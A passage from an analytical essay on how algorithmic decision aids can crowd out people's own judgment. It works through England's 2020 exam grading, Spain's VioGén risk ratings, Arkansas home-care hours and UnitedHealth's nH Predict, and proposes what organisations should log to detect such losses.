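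This result shows that intuition can improve if people first look carefully at the parts, but it doesn't show that the final intuitive score added anything to the ratings. An intuitive score can add more when it overlaps less with the ratings. Suppose the sum of the ratings and the intuitive score each correlate with performance at 0.40. Averaging them raises the accuracy to only 0.42 if they correlate with each other at 0.80, but to 0.46 if they correlate at 0.50.

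The fault-tree experiments suggest that a list of factors can also make people overlook whatever isn't on it. An interviewer who simply dislikes a recruit can still lower his final score. An organisation could limit how far the final score may depart from the ratings, but the limit would also apply to an interviewer who had noticed a decisive fact that the ratings don't cover, such as a broken leg.

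### Does the intuition have to be put into words?

| Method | What the person provides | Words needed? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information adjustment | A number to add or subtract | No | She counts something the tool already uses |
| Weight by past results | Her usual decision or estimate | No | It discounts rare but decisive facts |
| Own judgment first | An estimate | No | Earlier scores shape her new estimates |
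| Selective advice | An estimate | No | The system advises her when she is right |
| Complementary recommendations | A decision, sometimes against the advice | No | She follows advice she was meant to override |
| Reasoning cues | A decision | No | The cues crowd out what she noticed |
| Delayed overall judgment | Ratings of named parts, then an estimate | For the parts only | Bias returns in the final judgment |

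None of these methods requires the nurse to explain what alarmed her. Even for the delayed judgment, the hospital only has to name in advance the parts she will rate. She can rate a patient's colour as "very worrying" without being able to describe the shade of grey. A veto can also give her intuition weight, as in hospitals that let nurses call for urgent help simply because they are worried.

Making her give a reason first could weaken the judgment, as it did for the students who rated jam. It is safer to take the number first and ask afterwards for any reason she can give. (Alur and colleagues show that their method can also use free-form notes, so the reason needn't go to waste.)

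The case is different when the nurse vetoes a move to intensive care because the patient has refused it. She can state that reason in a sentence, and a doctor needs to hear it. The hospital also shouldn't judge that veto by whether the patient later deteriorates. So the form for an unexplained veto needs at least a question about whether the nurse is worried about the risk or acting on the patient's wishes.

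### Holding people to account for unexplained judgments

If a nurse doesn't have to give reasons, the hospital has to check her judgments by their results. It needs a record of who made each judgment, when, and whether she had seen the score. One nurse's record may be too short to judge her by. Suppose she flags a dozen patients a year from the group with a 10% score. If her flags are worthless, each patient has a 10% chance of deteriorating, and she has about one chance in nine of being right three or more times. If her flags are useful and each patient's chance is 30%, she has one chance in four of being right no more than twice. But 40 such nurses make 480 flags a year. About 144 of those patients would deteriorate if the flags were useful, compared with 48 if they were worthless. The hospital could then at least tell whether its nurses' worries deserve weight in general.

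Even these results can mislead, because successful treatment can make a correct flag look like a false alarm. The hospital could count urgent treatment as a bad outcome, as in the study of bleeding patients, and preferably have a clinician who hasn't seen the flag decide on that treatment. It should also compare results across groups of patients, because an unexplained number can reflect prejudice as easily as skill. The bail judges who became harsher towards non-white defendants after an unrelated crime probably couldn't have identified that crime as the reason.

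Combining judgments by formula also makes it unclear who is responsible. If a nurse says "add 45 points" and the system adds only 20 because of nurses' past results, the final figure is neither hers nor the original tool's. Alur and colleagues caution that accountability can require human decision-makers and that the paper's method doesn't settle such questions. A hospital that uses the method would have to name a person who can reject the combined figure and answer for the decision.

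How far people should be able to act on a judgment they can't explain depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake. Giving a patient a monitored bed because of an unexplained worry costs the hospital some money and may deprive another patient of the bed. A defendant jailed because of an unexplained worry loses his liberty and has no way to answer the worry. In either case, an intuition can be a reason to look again without settling the matter, as Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend when a doctor has a gut feeling about a child. A judge with a bad feeling about a defendant could ask him more questions, which would give him a chance to reply and might give her a reason she can state in court.

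## What has been lost in real use

A bad decision made with an algorithm isn't necessarily a case of crowding out. Suppose the triage tool gives a patient a 10% risk, he stays on an ordinary ward, and he dies. Perhaps nobody had noticed anything wrong with him, or the nurse saw his grey face but would have been too busy to act on it with or without a score. He might also have died even in a monitored bed.

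To count as a loss from crowding out, a case should meet four tests:

1. A relevant factor was missing from the data the aid used.
2. Someone involved in the case knew about it.
3. The aid, or the rules for using it, lowered the weight this factor got.
4. The outcome was worse than it would otherwise have been.

These tests are strict, and they miss one real harm. If a nurse doesn't visit a patient because his score is reassuring, nobody sees that his face is grey, and the case fails the tests because nobody knew he looked ill.

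Showing that a particular person would have done better is often impossible, but showing it for a group can be easier. If patients who worry nurses have a 55% risk of deteriorating, and a new rule makes the hospital ignore those worries, more patients will deteriorate without a monitored bed, even though nobody can say which of them a bed would have saved.

### England's exam grades in 2020

England's main school exams, GCSEs and A levels, were cancelled in summer 2020 because of the pandemic. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, by the exam regulator Ofqual, explains that schools instead gave each student the grade they believed the student would have achieved. They also ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual then standardised the grades with a statistical model. For most subjects in most schools, the model used the school's past results and the current students'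 earlier exam results to calculate how many of each grade to award, then assigned the grades in the teachers' ranked order. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) deals separately with schools that had few students in a subject, where past results were a poor guide.

The ranking preserved part of what teachers knew. If a student had worked much harder since Christmas, her teacher could move her up the list. But a ranking shows who is ahead, not by how much. Suppose a school's best physics student usually gets a B, and this year's best is the strongest the teacher has seen in twenty years. The teacher can rank her first, as he would the best student in any year, and the model may still give her a B. He knows how strong she is, but the model's data doesn't include this, and the rules give his knowledge of it almost no weight.

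However, Ofqual had good reason not to accept the teachers' grades as they stood. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) reports that almost all the teachers researchers interviewed said their predictions generally assumed that each student would have a good day in the exam, even though they realised that in any year a few don't.

This kind of optimism inflates the total even if every prediction is sensible. Suppose ten students each have a 70% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B. The best guess for each is an A, so the teacher predicts ten As, but an exam would produce about seven. Somebody has to lower three grades to get the total right, and the teacher can't tell which three from what they know. So totals don't show whether the teachers or the model were right about individual students, even if the teachers' totals were inflated and the model's were correct.

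Before the results came out, Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) assured schools that the model would give "the fairest and most accurate results possible". The public disagreed, and in August the government let students have their teachers' grades unless the model's were higher. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across groups overall, although many people suspected that the model had been hardest on poorer students. The gap between teachers' grades and the model's was larger for better-off students at A and A*, and larger for worse-off students at lower grades.

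This case fails only on the outcome, because the exams never took place and nobody can compare either set of grades with what students would have earned. The model very likely graded some exceptional students too low. The teachers' grades, which replaced the model's, were probably too high for many more students.

### Danger ratings for women in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate how likely a woman who reports abuse by a partner is to be abused again. An officer goes through a list of questions with her, such as whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and the software turns the answers into a rating. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. Her husband spent a night in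 custody, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Fatalities Reportedly Occur Despite VioGén Algorithm's Low or Negligible Risk Scores*, abusers have killed 247 women since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk.

That sounds damning, but a useful system could produce the same figure. Suppose nine in ten women get one of the two lowest ratings, and the others face seven times the risk. Then

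0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 7) = 56%

of the deaths will be among women with low ratings, which is the share the review found. If police protection saves some of the women with high ratings, the share will be larger still. The ratings do contain some information. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes figures showing that about 8% of women with a negligible rating reported further harm, compared with 14% of those with a low one. But one in twelve is a lot of women for a category called "negligible".

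Officers can raise a rating they think is too low. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cites a report by Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, which found that officers followed the algorithm 95% of the time. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attributes the same figure to a 2014 study, so these may not be independent findings.

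The 95% agreement rate might show that police have handed over the decision, as critics say, but that depends on how often officers know something that should change the rating. In the triage example, a nurse who made perfect use of what she saw would change who gets a monitored bed for only one patient in ten, so the ideal agreement rate would be 90%. An officer also influences the rating by how she asks the questions and enters the answers. To show that VioGén leads officers to give their own worries less weight, someone would have to know how worried they were before they saw the rating.

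AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* offers more direct but less precise evidence, reporting that some officers rely blindly on the software and that few have training in this kind of violence. An untrained officer may have little information of their own to lose by relying on it. The article also reports that victims' organisations think a low rating makes no sense, because abusers see a report to the police as a challenge. Their objection is a serious one about how police should treat women who report abuse, but it doesn't clearly show that the formula misses a factor. Every woman in the system has made a report, so a formula fitted to what later happened to such women would already reflect the average danger of reporting.

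People who never met the woman can also see her rating. Lina, the woman in the BBC's story, had a medium rating, and the BBC asks whether it affected a court's decision to deny her a restraining order. An officer who takes a woman's report has at least seen how frightened she is, but a judge who sees the rating in a file may have much less information to weigh against it.

The Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* counts 71 women who died between 2003 and 2021 after filing a report but not receiving a rating that brought police protection. Some of these deaths may not involve VioGén, since police only began using it in 2007. Eticas also claims that VioGén assigns only as many "extreme" ratings as the state can afford. If so, an officer may read the rating as a measure of danger when it also partly reflects the state's budget.

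VioGén may nevertheless have saved lives. The Star credits it with reducing repeat attacks overall, and AlgorithmWatch reports that hardly anyone thinks women would be safer without it. The statistics here all describe the version used before Spain introduced VioGén 2 in 2025. They show that many women died after low ratings, but not that any officer knew something the questionnaire missed and set it aside because of the rating.

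### Home care in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of state-funded help a disabled or elderly person would get with dressing, washing or eating. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' discretion with an algorithm. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) explains that the algorithm sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. The maximum for most people fell to just under 40 hours a week, from 48 in the programme for the elderly and 56 in the one for younger people.

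A nurse who visits someone at home can allow for almost anything she finds there. She might see that it takes an hour to dress a man with stiff limbs, or that the daughter who used to help at night has moved away. With the algorithm, nurses still carried out assessments, but what they noticed could change the hours of care only if one of its questions covered it.

Some people with severe physical disabilities sued the state. Their evidence was unusually good because the nurses and the algorithm had each produced a figure for the same needs. They alleged that the switch to the algorithm had cut their hours of care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, agreeing that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win.

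The lower limits caused part of the loss and would have reduced some people's hours even if nurses had kept their discretion. But the plaintiffs' average cut of 43% would take someone from the old maximum of 56 hours to about 32, well below the new limit for most people. If that average is right, the lower limits can't be the only cause.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* shows that a later ruling in 2018 barred Arkansas from using the algorithm because the state had not given people proper notice of the change. The courts didn't decide that the nurses' figures were correct. The plaintiffs' cases also don't show what happened to everyone else. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that around 100 people had come for help in a year, and that most had lost 20% to 60% of their hours. People whose hours rose had no reason to seek legal help, and Legal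 Aid complained that the department had published no data on who had gained or lost. Senior officials testified that they couldn't explain how the algorithm worked.

The state couldn't easily go back to letting nurses set the hours either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal official told Arkansas the government "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". This is the argument for using numbers to check insiders' judgment, and it has some force, since two nurses might give the same person very different hours. But ruling out discretion left no place for facts that only a visitor to the home would notice.

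In 2023 the department paid $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over reduced and terminated home care, and promised changes to prevent improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023). A settlement doesn't establish who was right, but people who need help to eat or wash are likely to suffer if they lose two-fifths of that help, so the Arkansas case comes closer than the others to meeting all four tests.

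### nH Predict and rehabilitation stays

Medicare Advantage is a private alternative to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65. Its insurers pay for a patient to recover in a nursing facility after a hospital stay, but only for as long as the patient needs it. naviHealth, part of the same group as the insurer UnitedHealthcare, estimates how long that will be using a tool called nH Predict, which compares the patient with past patients in a large database.

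*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a case in which the tool appears to have projected a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The two figures match closely, but one case could be a coincidence.

Nursing facility staff know things about a patient that such a comparison may omit, for instance that he still can't get to the toilet alone or that his wife is too frail to lift him. Some of this is in the facility's notes, but the tool may not use them. Employees told the news site STAT that technology was overriding their medical judgment even when patients obviously still needed care. *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of its investigation for the Online Journalism Awards, also reports that the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff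 who didn't comply risked dismissal.

The target applied to stays overall, so it allowed some exceptions. But suppose a team handles 100 patients with an average projection of 16.6 days, or 1,660 days in total. One per cent of that is 16.6 days, so a single patient who needs an extra two and a half weeks would use up the whole allowance. If a second patient needed as long, the team would have to send others home early to compensate. Under such a target, an employee can be quite sure that a patient needs more time and still give her own opinion very little weight.

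UnitedHealth disputes this account. A spokesperson for Optum, naviHealth's parent company, told Becker's that the tool is not used to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

### What the reversed denials show

People often claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the figure comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth and covers only denials that patients appealed. The same lawsuit alleges that about 0.2% of patients appeal. If patients appeal 20 of 10,000 denials and win 18, those 18 denials were wrong, but the appeals don't establish how many of the other 9,980 were. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

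Better figures exist for a different decision, whether to admit a patient to a nursing facility at all. PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026) summarises a federal review of 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of admission requests, patients or their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered on appeal. For every 10,000 requests, there were 1,200 refusals and 216 appeals, of which about 205 succeeded. At least 17% of the refusals were mistaken by the insurers' own later judgment, and nobody knows how many of the 984 refusals that weren't appealed were also mistaken.

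UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of appealed refusals, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Its refusal rate for these admissions rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. But UnitedHealthcare told the Senate investigators that nH Predict did not make decisions about admission. The rise may have come from naviHealth's staff, instructions or incentives, and there is no way to tell from these figures how much of it, if any, came from a score.

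### The lawsuit in late 2026

The lead plaintiff in the lawsuit is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

A judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) explains that UnitedHealthcare stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and that the plaintiffs allege it used AI instead. The court has not decided whether it did.

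This is a narrower question than whether the tool crowded out what people knew. UnitedHealth might win by showing that a physician made each decision, even if the physicians gave far too little weight to reports from the bedside. The case could still produce very informative evidence. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and about how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how long patients should stay. The company did not have to disclose the tool's data, rules or source code.

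The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients as a class, and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because in September the court (2026) extended an earlier deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest.

### The four cases side by side

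| Case | Was a relevant factor missing from the data? | Did someone know it? | Did the aid or its rules lower its weight? | Was the outcome worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades | Yes, such as how far ahead a student was | Yes, teachers | Yes, by rule | Probably for some students, but there were no exams to check against |
| VioGén | Probably in some cases | Not shown | Possibly, since police kept 95% of ratings | Women died after low ratings, but nobody has shown that the rating displaced what an officer knew |
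| Home care in Arkansas | Very likely | Very likely, nurses | Yes, by rule | Probably for the plaintiffs, unknown for others |
| nH Predict | Very likely | Yes, according to employees | Employees and plaintiffs say so, and the company denies it | Probably for some patients, but no court has ruled |

In England and Arkansas, an institution stopped people from acting on what they knew. That is easier to prove than a change in how someone weighs evidence, but it is a different problem. A state can fix it by giving nurses their discretion back, but discretion won't be enough if a score has changed what the nurses themselves find convincing.

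### Language models

As of late 2026, no documented case involving a language model appears to meet all four tests. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because people often consult a model in private, and the company that runs it seldom learns what they decided or how things turned out. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people who consulted models often left out symptoms, but the illnesses were invented, so nobody was harmed.

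Software that reads files for a human reviewer is a likely place for recorded factors to crowd out unrecorded ones. Such software existed before today's language models. Senate investigators found that in April 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved a tool that points clinicians to important evidence in a patient's file. In testing, it had cut the time for each review by six to ten minutes. According to the meeting minutes, the tool was never a valid reason to approve or deny a request, and the clinician had to verify the evidence.

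The company was also testing a separate model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. Refusals rose during the tests, and the company attributed the rise to evidence against approval that earlier reviewers had missed. If so, the model helped people make better use of the records. But refusals could also have risen because reviewers worked faster, started from the passages that software had picked out, and missed remarks it had passed over.

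### Why these losses leave so little trace

An auditor can only examine what somebody recorded. In the Allegheny hotline study, researchers could work out the correct scores because the missing facts were still in the county's databases. If a caller's frightened voice had worried a worker, and she had dropped the worry after seeing a low score, no database would have recorded either event.

The cases in England and Arkansas are easier to study because the authorities already had people's own judgments on file. Teachers' grades could be compared with the model's, and the hours of care nurses had set could be compared with the algorithm's. When a nurse reads a score before deciding, the hospital has only the score and her decision. If the two agree, the file looks the same whether she had no doubts, rightly dropped her doubts, or wrongly dropped them.

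The outcome is often missing as well. If an insurer stops paying and the patient goes home, the insurer may never learn whether he fell the following week. Even a known bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was wrong, since some patients deteriorate after good decisions. Eticas similarly argues that when someone attacks a woman VioGén rated as low risk, the people in charge can't tell whether the system made an error or worked as intended.

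Averages can hide a large change. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, but its refusal rate for all requests barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%. Insurers had to report only the overall rate, so regulators couldn't see the rise until the Senate investigators obtained the details. These refusals were recorded, which made them far easier to count than doubts that people abandoned.

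The known cases are therefore unlikely to be typical. They involve sudden changes that affected many people at once, or deaths that reporters investigated. A tool that leads each nurse to dismiss one justified worry a year would cause no scandal, but in a large health system it could do more harm than any of the four known cases.

### What an organisation would have to log

| What to record | What it helps to reveal |
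|---|---|
| The person's own judgment before they see the score | Whether the final decision moved away from it |
| Whether they have noticed something the aid lacks, and how much it matters | Which cases to examine |
| What the aid displayed, and when | Whether the judgment really came first |
| Whether they visited, called or asked further questions | Whether people have stopped looking |
| The decision, and any target or rule that limited it | Whether they changed their mind or had no choice |
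| What happened later, including to people who were refused | Whether setting the judgment aside did harm |

These records would still not show what people would have done without the aid. Finding that out requires some people to work without it for a while. Noti and Chen found that seeing scores for earlier cases changes people's unaided answers, so a hospital should compare whole wards that use the score with whole wards that don't, and not just hide the score for a few patients.

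Suppose half the wards show the triage score and half don't, and nurses on all of them record whether a patient looks gravely ill before they decide about a bed. Each half has 5,000 patients whose score is 10%, and nurses flag 500 of them as looking gravely ill. On the wards that don't show the score, 450 of the flagged patients get a monitored bed, compared with only 350 on the wards that do. Showing the score has therefore left 100 flagged patients without a monitored bed they would otherwise have had, and about 55 of them will deteriorate. An ordinary audit of the score would miss this. The hospital would also have to count any benefit to the other patients, because the score might have freed those beds for people who needed them more.

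This comparison probably understates the loss, because a nurse who has just ticked "looks gravely ill" may take her impression more seriously than if nobody had asked. The comparison also leaves out anything nobody noticed. To find out what people miss because they have stopped looking, the hospital would have to send nurses to a random sample of patients with reassuring scores and record what they find.

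An insurer could do something similar by reviewing a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Besides rereading the files, the reviewers would need to speak to each patient and the staff who were treating him, because the files may be missing the same facts that the tool lacked.

The log needs different entries for values. If a patient has refused intensive care, the hospital should record what she wanted, whether the person deciding knew this, and whether they followed her wishes.

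Organisations have a reason not to keep such logs. A record showing that a nurse was worried and the hospital did nothing would help anyone suing the hospital, and staff who know this may stop recording their worries. The Senate investigators want the government to collect refusal rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and tighten the rules against undue influence on human reviewers. These measures would help show where something had gone wrong, but none would require insurers to record what their reviewers thought before seeing the prediction.
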